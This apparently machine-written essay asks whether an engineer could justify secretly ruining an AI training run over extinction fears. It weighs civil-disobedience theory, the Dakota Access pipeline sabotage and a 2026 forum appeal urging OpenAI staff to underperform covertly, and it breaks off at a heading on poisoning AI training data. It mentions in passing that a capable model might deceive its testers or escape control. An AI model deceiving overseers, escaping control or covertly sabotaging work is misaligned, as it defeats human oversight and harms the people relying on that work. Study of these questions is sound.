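# Insider sabotage of AI projects: whether it can be justified and what past sabotage campaigns achieved

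## The question and the conditions a justification must meet

Insider sabotage is the deliberate damaging or disabling of a project by someone with trusted access to it. Insiders have done it at a nuclear power station and in a national census office, and outsiders have attacked pipelines, weapons plants, factory machines and crops for comparable reasons. Some of the people who build the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems now think those systems pose an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's future. The question is whether that belief could justify an employee in secretly disabling the project. The answer is partly moral, but it also depends on how earlier sabotage affected the targeted technologies, public support and the law.

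Consider an engineer at a private AI company in a democratic country. The company is partway through a training run, the weeks or months of computation during which a model learns from data. She believes the finished model has a 10% chance of causing human extinction. She could secretly ruin the run, and her colleagues would probably blame a technical fault.

A justification for sabotage has to meet conditions beyond a favourable count of expected deaths. If the insider puts the chance of extinction at ten per cent, the expected toll among eight billion people is 800 million, which far outweighs a wasted training run. But if she put the chance at one in a million, the expected toll would still be 8,000, and most people would think saving that many lives worth a great deal of wasted computing. On this count alone, anyone who named a small probability of extinction could justify sabotage, whether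 or not the fear was well founded.

### The engineer's other options

Sabotage is only one of her options. They differ in whether she acts openly or covertly, whether she withholds her own work or damages the company's, and whether the act is legal.

| Option | Open or covert | Effect on the project | Usual legal position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objecting to managers | Open | None directly | Lawful |
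| Refusing a particular task | Open | Withholds some of one person's work | Usually lawful, though it may cost her the job |
| Resigning | Open | Withholds all of one person's work | Lawful |
| Whistleblowing: disclosing wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it | Either | Releases information | Lawful through protected channels; otherwise often a breach of contract or of secrecy law |
| Striking | Open | Withholds many people's work | Lawful in most democracies, within limits |
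| Work-to-rule: doing what the contract demands and no more | Usually open | Withholds extra effort | Usually lawful |
| Sabotage | Usually covert | Damages or disables it | Unlawful |

The categories sometimes overlap. Deliberately bad work, for instance, looks like withholding but can wreck a project as surely as damage does. The difference between withholding and damaging still matters, because an engineer who resigns takes away only her own labour and leaves the company free to carry on, while one who ruins a training run makes the decision for the company, her colleagues and everyone who wanted the model.

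Withholding work can do more harm than sabotage, though. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz observed that a lawful strike by ambulance workers may do more harm than minor vandalism, a point Kimberley Brownlee and Candice Delmas discuss in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience*. Similarly, a walkout by all the staff who keep a company's computers running might cost it more than one spoiled training run. The size of the loss alone therefore cannot explain what is especially troubling about sabotage.

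### Rawls on civil disobedience

Philosophers who write about principled lawbreaking usually start from *A Theory of Justice* (1971), by the American philosopher John Rawls. *John Rawls on Civil Disobedience*, a reprint of sections 55 to 59 of that book, defines civil disobedience as "a public, nonviolent, conscientious yet political act contrary to law", usually one that aims to change a law or government policy. For Rawls, the lawbreaker is addressing her fellow citizens. She tells the majority that it is violating principles of justice it already accepts and asks it to reconsider.

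Rawls compared civil disobedience to public speech, which can persuade only the people who hear it. This is the reason for the publicity condition, which requires lawbreakers to act openly and answer for what they did. He argued for nonviolence on the same basis, since injuring people or interfering with their liberties obscures the appeal and makes it look like a threat.

Accepting punishment shows that the lawbreaker respects the law in general while she breaks one part of it, and it serves as a pledge of her sincerity. Rawls remarked that people find it hard to convince others that they are acting from conscience, and may not even be sure of it themselves. If the engineer acts in secret and expects to get away with it, she never has to find out whether she believes in her cause enough to go to prison for it.

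An act can fit the definition and still be unjustified. Rawls wanted civil disobedience limited mainly to serious breaches of equal liberty and blatant denials of equal opportunity, such as barring a minority from voting, which anyone can recognise without studying how institutions work. He left out most economic policy because judging it takes speculative theory, extensive statistics and "shrewd judgment and plain hunch", and because self-interest and prejudice can influence the judgment unnoticed. By that test, an estimate that an unfinished model has a 10% chance of killing everyone belongs with the economic questions, because it is a forecast about which informed people disagree widely. The wrong would be immense if it happened, but the majority cannot see it the way it can see a ban on voting.

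Rawls also required that lawbreaking be a last resort. Dissenters must have tried lawful means in good faith, or have good grounds for thinking them useless. Too much lawbreaking can wear down respect even for a just constitution, so they should be sure they need it. It is enough that earlier appeals have shown the majority to be "immovable or apathetic". Rawls did not ask dissenters to exhaust every legal avenue, since one can always send another petition. He treated the condition as a presumption that extreme cases can override. If a legislature banned the religion of a weak minority, its members would not have to try ordinary lobbying first.

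A real threat of extinction seems extreme if anything is. But the exception for the persecuted sect applied because the majority's open hostility made further appeals pointless. A company that underrates a danger has shown no such hostility and may still listen.

Another condition concerns how many groups break the law at once. Rawls argued that if one aggrieved group may break the law, so may every other group with an equally good case, and that the constitution may suffer if they all do so together. He therefore asked such groups to coordinate. Brownlee and Delmas object in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that there may be no time for that, and that one group's refusal to cooperate should not make another's protest wrong. The reasoning behind the condition still holds, however, and it gives the engineer an awkward test, which is whether she could accept other people acting on her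 rule. An engineer at a rival company who sincerely believes that any delay will hand the technology to a dictatorship may want to disable the safety checks holding up a launch. A laboratory worker who sincerely believes that a vaccine will kill millions may want to sabotage it.

### Where the engineer falls outside the theory

Rawls wrote about citizens who address a democratic majority in a nearly just society. The engineer acts against an employer, which does not make laws. She is also not trying to persuade anyone, since sabotage that goes as planned makes the run fail without changing anyone's mind.

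The insider's aim is a larger obstacle to calling her sabotage civil disobedience than the fact that her target is a company. Brownlee and Delmas, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, cite theorists who accept banks, trade unions, laboratories and private universities as targets of civil disobedience. But the entry distinguishes civil disobedience, which is essentially a message, from environmental sabotage and animal rescue, which mainly aim to prevent something. People may read a message into a rescue, but the rescuer has succeeded once the animals are out.

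Rawls described two other kinds of disobedience. Conscientious refusal is disobeying a direct order on grounds of conscience, with the authorities' knowledge. Conscientious evasion is doing so secretly, and his example was breaking a fugitive slave law. Both terms fit an engineer who declines a task better than one who ruins a training run. Rawls also required less of people who refuse. A soldier, for example, need not carry out an inherently evil command while waiting for an appeal to higher authority. By the same reasoning, an engineer may stop working on a model immediately, but she needs a stronger justification to stop everyone else from working on it.

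In Rawls's theory of civil disobedience, the saboteur most resembles the militant, who disrupts and resists, may try to evade the penalty, and thinks the majority's sense of justice is mistaken or powerless. Rawls said that militant action is "surely justified" in certain circumstances, but he set those circumstances aside as outside his subject. Showing that sabotage is not civil disobedience therefore rules out only one defence. Another may apply, such as defence of others, which justifies harming people or their property to stop them from wrongfully endangering third parties.

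### Covert and destructive disobedience

Later philosophers have tried either to widen the idea of civil disobedience to include the acts that Rawls left out, or to defend some disobedience that is not civil.

Brownlee took the first course in *Conscience and Conviction* (2012). For her, disobedience is civil when it comes from conscientious conviction and tries to communicate that conviction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she allows secrecy beforehand so long as the lawbreaker takes responsibility afterwards. Other writers had already pointed out a practical reason for secrecy, since advance warning lets the authorities prevent the act. Edward Snowden, the contractor who leaked documents about mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency in 2013, fits this looser test because he copied the files covertly and then gave his name and his reasons.

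An engineer who ruined a run and came forward the next morning would only partly meet this condition, because Brownlee also holds that civil disobedients should persuade rather than coerce. An engineer who let her colleagues blame a technical fault would do worse, because on Brownlee's account a dissenter who hides to avoid detection gives others reason to doubt her seriousness.

Brownlee would also let disobedients offer two defences in court. One is an excuse based on the depth and sincerity of their beliefs. The other is a justification of necessity, for a reasonable and sparing response to threats to basic needs. Survival is plainly a basic need. But the engineer's sincerity supports only the excuse. It may reduce her blame, but it has no bearing on whether she was right.

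Delmas (2026), in *Civil and Uncivil Disobedience*, keeps the narrow definition and asks whether lawbreaking that falls outside it can still be right. She calls such acts uncivil disobedience, meaning principled lawbreaking that is covert, evasive, forceful or offensive. In one of her examples, anonymous activists broke into an office of the FBI, the US federal police agency, stole more than a thousand classified documents and gave them to reporters. The documents exposed COINTELPRO, an unconstitutional FBI programme, which ended after the *Washington Post* reported on them. She argues that this covert crime strengthened the rule of law.

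The burglars' example gives the engineer only limited support. They hid their names at the time but published what they had found, so the public could judge both the programme and the break-in. Delmas also denies that there is any general right to uncivil disobedience. The political theorist William Scheuerman has complained that the category is a catch-all for acts as different as whistleblowing, sabotage and armed resistance. Delmas replies that the label is only a starting point and that each kind of act needs its own defence. If Delmas is right, calling the engineer's plan "uncivil disobedience" does almost nothing to settle whether the engineer may carry it out.

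The philosopher Ten-Herng Lai makes a more ambitious argument in *Justifying Uncivil Disobedience* (2019), starting from premises that defenders of civil disobedience already hold. People have a duty to obey the law because obedience serves certain values, such as supporting just institutions, rescuing others from danger or respecting fair democratic procedure. Civil disobedience is justified when obedience undermines those values and open, peaceful lawbreaking serves them. But in some situations a covert or destructive act serves the same values better than a sit-in would. Anyone who accepts the argument for civil disobedience must then accept it for some uncivil acts too, or give up both.

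Lai's examples include ecotage, the sabotage of machines or buildings that contribute to ecological destruction. If ecotage prevents a serious danger to people's health, the duty to rescue favours it over obedience. Lai also rejects the assumption that sabotage must impose a greater burden than civil protest. Protesters who block an airport runway burden passengers who did nothing wrong, whereas sabotage can burden the firm responsible. He thinks people who knowingly do wrong may fairly bear more of the burden of stopping it.

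This is probably the best philosophical support the engineer can find, but it requires the act to be necessary and proportionate. Lai also defends ecotage on the assumption that it will "genuinely save people's lives". The engineer has only a forecast about a machine that does not exist yet, whereas scientists can measure what a polluting plant puts into a river.

Secrecy is a problem for her here too. Lai distinguishes identity publicity, where the public knows who acted, from anonymous publicity, where it knows only that someone did, and he thinks the anonymous kind is enough for moral accountability. A ruined run that passes for a technical fault has neither. Even anonymous publicity seems to provide little accountability in a case like this one. The public can condemn an unsigned act, but it cannot question the saboteur about her evidence, which is most of what needs judging when she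 acts on a forecast of extinction.

### Five questions for any act of sabotage

Take away the demand that lawbreakers address a majority, and what remains of these accounts comes down to five questions.

1. Is the threat real and wrongful? The engineer needs evidence for her 10% that would move a competent person who did not already share her fear. The danger must also be one that the company has no right to impose. A lethal risk to eight billion people who never agreed to it looks like a clear wrong, but that too depends on the size of the risk and on what the company is doing to reduce it.

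2. Would the act work? Ruining the run saves nobody if the company starts again the following week, or if a competitor finishes an equivalent model in the spring. Delay has value only if someone uses the time. Sabotage can also backfire, for instance by discrediting colleagues who were giving the same warning openly.

3. Is it proportionate? Proportionality requires that the harm done not be excessive beside the harm prevented. What the engineer should weigh is the fall in risk that her act would bring about, which may be far smaller than 10% and could be zero. Against it she must set the company's loss, the suspicion that falls on her colleagues, and whatever good the model would have done.

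4. Were other means exhausted? Strictly, as Rawls saw, they never are. The fair demand is that she has tried the lawful options in good faith, or can show why they would fail. A single unanswered memo would not meet it.

5. Who answers for it? Rawls thought that each citizen must decide for herself whether lawbreaking is justified, and that she stays accountable for the decision, with the electorate as the final court of appeal. A saboteur whom nobody ever identifies has kept the decision and escaped the accounting.

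## The Dakota Access pipeline and the argument from defending others

Someone who acts in defence of others has to stop a person or company from wrongfully harming them, but does not have to persuade anybody. Philosophers have applied this argument to sabotage against fossil fuel companies, and two women in Iowa acted on similar reasoning in 2016 and 2017.

### What Reznicek and Montoya did

The Dakota Access pipeline carries crude oil about 1,170 miles from North Dakota to Illinois. It crosses the Missouri River upstream of the Standing Rock Sioux reservation. Thousands of people gathered there to protest its construction because the tribe feared that a rupture would ruin its water supply. Jessica Reznicek and Ruby Montoya lived in Des Moines with the Catholic Workers, a religious movement committed to nonviolence and serving the poor. On the night of the US presidential election in November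 2016, they set fire to five or six construction machines (accounts differ) at an Iowa work site. They then damaged valves and equipment elsewhere along the route until May 2017. They hurt nobody, partly because, as Grist reported, they went to empty sites at night.

In July 2017 Reznicek and Montoya confessed outside the Iowa Utilities Board, the state body that had granted the pipeline its permits. Montoya told the news programme Democracy Now! that they had first tried every other option, and had hoped to cost the company so much that it would abandon the project. Reznicek said that they had delayed construction for weeks, "turning into months", but that oil was now flowing and they had failed.

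The failure is unsurprising because the damage was small relative to the project. A judge later ordered the two women to repay about $3.2 million between them, less than 0.1% of the pipeline's $3.8 billion cost.

Prosecutors waited until September 2019 to charge each woman with nine felonies, which carried up to 110 years in prison. Both pleaded guilty to one count of conspiracy to damage an energy facility. The main issue at sentencing was the terrorism enhancement, a federal guideline that raises the recommended sentence for certain crimes if the offender meant to influence the government by intimidation or coercion, or to retaliate against it. It raised Reznicek's recommended range from 37–46 months to 210–240 months. In June 2021 Judge Rebecca Goodgame Ebinger sentenced her to 96 months, far below the enhanced range but more than twice the top of the ordinary one. The U.S. Attorney's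 Office, Southern District of Iowa, in *Des Moines Woman Sentenced to Eight Years in Prison for Conspiracy* (2021), called the offence "a federal crime of terrorism".

Montoya received a six-year sentence in September 2022, also with the enhancement. She had tried to withdraw her plea, and her new lawyer alleged that undercover operatives had incited the women to use fire. The judge refused, so the allegation was never tested at trial.

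Reznicek appealed, arguing that she had attacked a private company and not the government. In *United States v. Jessica Reznicek* (2022), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit upheld her sentence without deciding whether her argument was right. Judge Ebinger had stated that she would have imposed 96 months anyway, so any error in applying the terrorism enhancement was "harmless". Grist attributed half of the eight years to the enhancement, which is hard to reconcile with Ebinger's statement. In *New Canaries, Old Coal Mines* (2026), the lawyer Vincent Benlloch considers this use of the enhancement new and troubling. He cites earlier research finding that every reported appeal decision applying it to domestic terrorism had involved violence or a conspiracy to commit violence. The broadcaster WDBO, in *Climate activist who targeted Dakota Access Pipeline sentenced to 6 years*, noted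 that another federal judge had just declined to apply it to a militiaman who brought a weapon to the US Capitol during the riot of 6 January 2021, and had sentenced him to 87 months.

The women's openness hurt them considerably. The authorities apparently had no leads before the confession. Judge Ebinger called Reznicek's motives "laudable, though ultimately misguided", but held it against her that she had created a grave risk to others and encouraged people to imitate her, which was partly the purpose of the confession. Rawls wanted lawbreakers to act publicly and accept the penalty, and the two women came much closer to that than an engineer who lets her colleagues blame a technical fault. They were also outsiders, who owed the company no loyalty as employees.

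Reznicek left federal prison for a halfway house in October 2025 (Hanson, 2025, *Woman convicted of vandalizing Dakota Access Pipeline is out of prison*). The pipeline has run continuously since mid-2017. The US Army Corps of Engineers granted an easement, a legal right of way, for the river crossing in May 2026, and the Standing Rock Sioux Tribe went back to court in October (Dura, 2026, *Standing Rock Sioux Tribe Files New Lawsuit*). Federal approvals in the same year nearly doubled the permitted flow of oil (Mindock, 2026, *A decade on, Standing Rock Sioux Tribe sues*).

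### Arridge's argument

The philosopher Alexander Arridge (2023), in *Should We Blow Up a Pipeline?*, argues that sabotage of this general kind can be justified as defence of others. He writes about ecotage, with climate change as his main example, and does not discuss the Iowa case. His argument has five premises.

1. Runaway climate change will severely harm many present and future people.
2. Certain agents, such as large oil companies, culpably and wrongly contribute a great deal to it.
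3. Anyone who culpably and wrongly harms others becomes liable to defensive harm, so long as that harm is effective and proportionate.
4. The victims, or people acting on their behalf, have a pro tanto permission to inflict it.
5. Destroying such an agent's property can be both proportionate to the harm it does and effective at halting or slowing it.

He concludes that ecotage is pro tanto justified to the extent that it is an effective and proportionate defence. "Pro tanto" means there is a real reason in favour of the act, which other reasons may outweigh.

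The second premise holds only if companies can be blamed. Arridge points out that people already blame them, in law and in ordinary speech, and that a board's decisions belong to the company and not to any one director. He thinks oil companies act wrongly because they have long known that their business is extremely harmful and that they could avoid the harm. They cannot claim that the economic system leaves them no choice, because they spend heavily on lobbying to preserve that system.

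In the third premise, a person is liable to a harm if inflicting it would not wrong him. Arridge imagines an attacker, Bob, who is certain to break your arm unless you break his little finger. Breaking the finger does not wrong Bob, because he lost his usual claim against it by attacking you. Killing him to save your arm would wrong him, because it would be disproportionate. And if breaking his finger would cause enormous harm to a bystander, you should not do it, even though it would not wrong Bob. This is why the fourth premise gives only a pro tanto permission. Arridge sees no good reason to reserve that permission for the victim, so a third party may use it too.

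Most writers on self-defence add a necessity condition, under which the defender must use the least harmful means that would work. Arridge thinks this demands too much. Suppose you could stop an attacker either with a hard blow, which is almost certain to succeed, or by tickling his cheek with a feather, which would also work because he happens to be very ticklish. You have no way of knowing he is ticklish, so it would be absurd to say that you wronged him by choosing the blow. Arridge therefore requires only that the defence be effective, judged partly by what the defender could know and how likely the act was to succeed. On this view, sabotage by activists could be permissible even where years of peaceful campaigning might also have worked.

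Arridge considers three objections. The first is that sabotage may injure bystanders, and he replies that careful planning can reduce the danger to a permissible level. The second is that it may turn the public against the climate movement. He doubts this, citing historical movements whose militants made the moderates look more reasonable, though he grants that the question is empirical. Polling on environmental sabotage is directly relevant. The third is that higher oil prices would hurt the world's poorest people. He answers that so many other decisions come between a blown-up pipeline and the price of oil that the saboteur may not be responsible for the price, and that temporary harm to people now may be worth a far larger benefit to future generations.

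Arridge's reply about prices weakens another part of his argument. He says ecotage could work by halting a destructive activity directly or by making investors see polluting projects as too risky. The second method works entirely through other people's decisions. If those decisions relieve the saboteur of responsibility for the harms, it is hard to see how she can claim credit for the benefits.

### Malm's case for sabotage

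Arridge refers readers to Andreas Malm's *How to Blow Up a Pipeline* (2021) for evidence that ecotage works. Malm is a Swedish scholar and climate activist, and his argument is more political than moral. He holds that ruling classes will never give up fossil fuels voluntarily, that three decades of marches and summits have proved this, and that movements now remembered as peaceful, such as those for women's suffrage and against apartheid, depended on some destruction of property. He told The New Yorker's podcast *The Political Scene* that he favours "destroying machines, property—not harming people". *On Andreas Malm's How to Blow Up a Pipeline* (2024), a journal discussion of the book, describes one of his smaller examples, in which activists disabled the tyres of large cars in wealthy parts of Stockholm and left leaflets explaining why.

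The leaflets are essential to the strategy. Malm wants sabotage to make carrying on more expensive and to frighten governments into dealing with the moderates, and neither can happen unless people know that it was sabotage. Arridge's investors would have to know this too. A training run that seems to have failed by accident won't frighten governments, and investors who hear of it will conclude at most that the company has poor engineers. Disguised sabotage therefore has to be justified by its direct effects alone.

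There are also doubts about Malm's history. A review of climate sabotage by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, cites research by Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, who found that nonviolent resistance movements since 1900 succeeded twice as often as violent ones. The review acknowledges that these movements differ in many ways from the climate struggle, and its own explanation of why sabotage may fail against fossil fuels seems more useful here. In the winter of 1936–37, workers at General Motors could win by occupying the few plants that made car bodies, because nothing else could run without them. Fossil fuels have no such bottleneck, since they are part of everyday life all over the world.

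### Why courts usually reject the necessity defence

Reznicek and Montoya pleaded guilty, so no jury considered whether the danger excused them. A necessity defense would probably have failed. American courts generally expect the defendant to show that she chose the lesser evil, that the harm was imminent, that she could reasonably expect her act to prevent it, and that she had no lawful alternative. Climate protesters may persuade a court on the first point but fail on the others, because climate damage builds up over decades, a day's stoppage barely changes it, and judges tend to count voting, lobbying and litigation as alternatives even when they have failed. Judges are also reluctant to let a jury overrule a decision that a legislature or regulator was entitled to make, and Iowa's state board had approved the pipeline. Opponents were also still challenging the pipeline in court. In 2020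 a federal judge ordered a more rigorous environmental review of the river crossing, though oil kept flowing.

Defendants do sometimes win. In 2007 six activists occupied the chimney of the Kingsnorth coal power station in England to try to shut it down, and a jury acquitted them of criminal damage. They relied on "lawful excuse", a defence in the English law on property damage, and argued that stopping the plant for a day had protected property worth more than what they had damaged. It was easier for them than for most protesters to show how their action prevented harm, because a coal plant stops emitting when it stops burning coal.

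A court's refusal to excuse an act does not show that the act was wrong, because judges have to set rules that mistaken and dishonest people will also invoke. But the legal tests of imminence and causation closely resemble the moral ones, so an engineer who could not meet them in court should worry that the sabotage fails the moral tests too.

### An AI company in place of the oil company

Arridge's first premise has to change to fit the case of the engineer who gives the unfinished model a 10% chance of causing human extinction. Oil companies are doing harm that scientists can already observe, whereas the AI company is creating a risk of harm that, by her own estimate, probably won't happen. The Iowa case is closer to hers than Arridge's main example is, because the women mostly talked about the threat to drinking water from a pipeline rupture, which also may or may not happen.

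A person can be liable to defensive force even when the harm they threaten is not certain, though. If a man puts one round in a ten-chambered revolver, spins it and points it at a sleeping stranger, a passer-by who smashes the gun does not wrong him, even though it would probably not have fired. A careful driver also imposes a small risk of death on strangers, but nobody may slash her tyres to protect the neighbourhood, because she keeps the risk low, other people have the same freedom to drive, and driving does a lot of good.

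An AI developer is more like the gunman than the driver if the 10% estimate is right, and it puts eight billion people at risk. But nobody knows the true probability. Informed estimates range from negligible to very high, and the developer also expects its model to do a great deal of good. Arridge's tests of knowledge and avoidability help somewhat. A company whose leaders have warned publicly about extinction cannot plead ignorance of the danger. It may still say that it cannot avoid the risk, since a less careful rival would build the same thing. That excuse is stronger than the oil companies' version if the AI company is putting real effort into safety, but much weaker if it also lobbies against rules that would slow all developers down together.

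Arridge's third premise may not cover a developer who has carefully examined the evidence and sincerely believes the model is safe, because she is not obviously culpable. He notes that some philosophers, including Jeff McMahan, base liability on moral responsibility for a threat, which does not always require blame. On that view, even the sincere developer could be liable. But an engineer who relies on that view is no longer relying on the claim that, according to Arridge, no philosopher of self-defence disputes.

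#### How near the danger must be

The threat is usually required to be imminent because waiting otherwise leaves time for a better option to appear. That reason doesn't apply if waiting would mean losing the last chance to prevent the harm. A prisoner whose captor plans to kill her next week may fight back today if today is the only time he leaves the door open. So the engineer doesn't need to show that extinction is days away. If a finished model could escape the company's control, the last safe moment to stop it might come well before any harm.

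She does have to show that this is the last chance to prevent the catastrophe, and a training run is unlikely to be. Between the run and any catastrophe there will normally be tests, a decision about release, and months in which people outside the company can see what the model does. Someone could call a halt at any of these stages. A sufficiently capable model might deceive its testers or do damage before release, but that adds another uncertain step to the forecast, and she would need evidence about this particular model.

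#### Whether property damage is a lesser wrong

Damaging property is a lesser wrong than injuring people, and Malm and Arridge both rely on this. A company can recover money, or at least get a court order for it, though Reznicek will probably never pay most of the $3.2 million, according to a friend whom Hanson quotes. If only a corporation's computing bill were at stake, it would be strange to let that outweigh any serious chance of saving billions of lives.

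The damage from ruining a training run can spread further. Everyone can see that a burnt bulldozer does not work, but a secretly damaged model may go on working badly, and the company may release it to people who depend on it. The company's engineers may also draw false conclusions about what went wrong, including about safety. Customers are in the position of Arridge's bystander. Nothing the company has done makes them liable to harm, so the saboteur would need a separate justification for exposing them to it.

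### Why effectiveness carries most of the weight

Even if the engineer is right about the danger and the company's guilt, her sabotage is justified only if ruining the run would reduce the danger. Arridge builds this requirement into the third, fourth and fifth premises. Even a guilty company is not liable to harm that protects nobody, so useless sabotage would wrong it. Proportionality also requires some prevented harm to weigh the damage against.

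Arridge offers the least support for this premise. He says he cannot settle the empirical question and defends the claim only "in theory". The direct mechanism he describes is that destroying a machine stops its work. In Iowa, the work stopped for some weeks. At an AI company, staff can restart a run from a saved copy or begin again, and a rival may be only a few months behind. The women's chances should also be judged by what they could know in advance, as Arridge recommends. In November 2016, they were attacking a nearly finished multibillion-dollar project a few machines at a time.

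Some people will reply that the odds hardly matter when everyone's life is at stake. The arithmetic seems to favour them. Let *p* be the chance of extinction if the engineer does nothing and *q* the chance if she ruins the run. The number of lives she can expect to save is

8 billion × (*p* − *q*).

If *p* is 10% and sabotage has a one-in-a-thousand chance of preventing a catastrophe that would otherwise happen, then *q* is 9.99% and sabotage saves 800,000 lives in expectation. If the chance is only one in a million, the expected saving is still 800 lives, which outweighs any plausible computing bill.

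This is partly right. A woman with a slim chance of fighting off a murderer may certainly try, even though she will probably fail. But the harm from her attempt falls on the murderer. Arridge's example of an effective defence was a blow almost certain to succeed, and he does not say how low the odds can be before an act stops counting as effective. If a large enough stake can always make up for worse odds, the effectiveness condition excludes nothing in cases of extinction, because anyone who can describe how sabotage might lead to survival has met it.

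The more serious mistake is to assume that *q* is smaller than *p*. A company that has lost two months may shorten its safety tests to catch up. A competitor that tests less may take the lead. Managers who discover the sabotage may lock cautious employees out of the work. If such effects raised *q* to just 10.01%, the same formula would give 800,000 expected deaths instead of 800,000 lives saved. A huge stake makes the expected benefit or harm larger, but it doesn't help the engineer tell which of the two to expect. She has little reason to trust her guess about effects as small as a hundredth of a percentage point.

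The best case for sabotage therefore doesn't rely on long odds. Suppose tests have shown that a particular model is dangerous, and competent colleagues outside the company's chain of command accept the results. Managers have seen them too and intend to go ahead tomorrow. No competitor is close. A regulator can stop the project but needs two weeks to do so. The engineer can disable the system for those two weeks without endangering anyone, and she will say what she did as soon as it is done. AI is also closer to having the bottleneck that fossil fuels lack, because only a few companies can train the most advanced models. Arridge's argument seems sound in these circumstances, and it would be disproportionate to insist on the company's property rights.

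The strongest reply is that, even granting all of that, the case worked because somebody was ready to use the two weeks. If a regulator, a court or a board is willing to act on the evidence, the engineer can usually take it to them and leave the run alone. If none of them is willing, the delay will probably run out with nothing changed, as it did in Iowa. Sabotage has a distinct use only when the right people would act but cannot act in time. That may happen, but to know that it is happening, the engineer has to predict how regulators, competitors and her own managers will behave over the following weeks, and her knowledge of the model gives her no special skill at that.

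## Two calls in 2026 to undermine AI from inside: promises and secrecy

Unlike Jessica Reznicek and Ruby Montoya, the engineer has signed a contract with the company she would sabotage. Her colleagues rely on her work, and her plan depends on them not finding out. Two public appeals in early 2026 raised these problems. One urged the staff of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, to keep their jobs but stop doing them well. In the other, anonymous people who reportedly work in the AI industry asked website owners to help corrupt the data that AI models learn from.

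### The appeal to OpenAI staff

An engineer posted the first appeal on a forum where people worried about AI debate one another, within days of OpenAI's decision to work for the US military. Anthropic, a rival AI company, had wanted a guarantee that humans would stay involved in the use of autonomous weapons. According to the engineer, OpenAI had accepted a contract that required human oversight only where the law did. The engineer also blamed AI for voice-cloning scams, political bots and a flood of machine-written scientific papers, and accused OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, of a long pattern of deception. The post mentioned in passing that everyone would probably lose an AI race, but extinction was not its main subject.

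The author thought cancelled subscriptions would barely hurt OpenAI, because most of its money came from investors. Other people were telling employees that they had a duty to resign, but the author said their only duty was to stop doing good work. The author argued that they had little to fear, since anyone OpenAI fired during an AI boom would soon find another job. Some of the author's suggestions amounted to slacking off, while others required pretence.

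Several readers were appalled. One said the harms listed in the post were at best reasons to resign and protest, and that the author had barely tried to justify going further. Other readers defended all or part of the idea, and the argument turned to what employees owe their employer.

### What an employee owes

The critics' main point was that an employee who objects to OpenAI can leave. She can do so at any time and will probably earn good money elsewhere. Leaving is enough for someone who only wants no part in the company's work, but not for someone who wants to prevent a harm, because the work will go on without her. A forced labourer who works badly on purpose can say that nobody would let him stop. An OpenAI engineer who does the same has no such excuse, because she stays by choice and accepts a salary for work she is only pretending to do.

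One defender replied that employees agree to do certain work for certain pay, not to advance the company's interests or the chief executive's idea of them. On this view, a written contract spells out obligations so that neither side has to rely on unspoken ones. A critic answered that every agreement has an unwritten clause that neither party is secretly trying to harm the other. The critic added that people who reject this clause are exhausting to deal with, because everyone has to guard against them.

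The defender seems right about effort. An engineer who goes home at five and has no enthusiasm for the company's mission has broken no promise. Most people work largely for money, and their employers know it. But the critic is right that no contract could work without the unwritten clause, because nobody can list in advance every way of spoiling a job.

The objection about colleagues is harder to answer than the one about the company. The same defender felt loyal to the team and not necessarily to the firm, yet the team has to deal with covertly bad work. Suppose an engineer tells a teammate that she has checked a component when she has not. He builds on it, spends weeks wondering why his own work fails, and perhaps takes the blame. He may have opposed the military contract as strongly as she did.

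Another defence was that OpenAI had broken its promises first. It began as a philanthropic project to develop AI openly for everyone's benefit, then turned to profit and finally to military work. People who had joined for the original mission could say they had worked under false pretences. The post's most persistent critic agreed that this was a fair point.

A broken promise does release the other side from some obligations. An employee who accepted lower pay or longer hours for the mission may withdraw the extra effort, and may have a claim to compensation. Her right to keep taking the money while secretly breaking her side of the agreement is much less clear. A tenant whose landlord refuses to mend the roof may be entitled to withhold rent or move out, but he may not stay and secretly damage the plumbing. The argument from broken promises is also weaker for anyone who joined after OpenAI's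 commercial aims were public.

The author compared the situation to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating a cooperative partner, but both do badly if both cheat. The author argued that OpenAI's leaders had cheated and so deserved the same in return. One reader pointed to a version in which players sometimes make the wrong move by accident. Even when both players mean to cooperate, each can feel that the other keeps betraying them, and a player who punishes every apparent betrayal can start a feud neither wanted. That seems a real danger for anyone judging a company they already dislike.

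#### Work-to-rule and covert underperformance

Some readers wanted to distinguish work-to-rule from damage. One thought work-to-rule was probably justified against an evil employer because it needs no outright lies, but considered anything beyond it dubious.

A useful test is whether the employee could tell her manager what she was doing and keep doing it. She can announce a work-to-rule and continue with it; he may be annoyed, but the protest may even gain supporters. If she is only pretending to try, her protest ends as soon as he finds out. Much of the forum post's advice fails this test.

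Even honest work-to-rule can do harm, depending on who takes part. One reader predicted that only some employees would respond to the appeal, which would leave OpenAI less safe without slowing it down. The employees most likely to respond are presumably those who worry most about what the company is building. If they stop making an effort, their less worried colleagues will do more of the work, including checking that models are safe.

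### When other people's lives are at stake

An employment contract cannot oblige anyone to help kill strangers. A lorry driver who learns that the medicine he is carrying is contaminated must not deliver it, whatever he has signed. If his manager is about to hand the keys to another driver, most people would think it acceptable for him to disable the lorry. Loyalty to the AI company is therefore a weak objection to sabotage if the engineer is right about the danger and her sabotage would prevent it.

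But the driver knows that the medicine is contaminated and can explain himself to the police as soon as they arrive, while the engineer has a forecast and does not intend to explain herself to anyone. One of the forum's readers, who had thought about this difference, had once considered joining OpenAI to do a bad job there and judged it a close call. The reader ruled out turning against an employer after joining in good faith, unless the fate of the world was at stake and the evidence was far better than in this case. Otherwise everyone who had trusted the reader for years would have to wonder whether the reader would turn on them too.

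The engineer's duty to be honest with her colleagues is harder to set aside than her loyalty to the company. If an AI system is dangerous, the world will probably learn this from engineers' test results and warnings, which other people have to take on trust. Once managers know that safety-minded staff sometimes falsify results for the good of humanity, they have an excuse to ignore any warning they dislike. An engineer who lies to prevent a catastrophe therefore also damages the credibility of other people who share her fears. That harm would be worth accepting to prevent extinction, but it is a lot to risk for a doubtful chance of delaying a single model.

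### Poison Fountain

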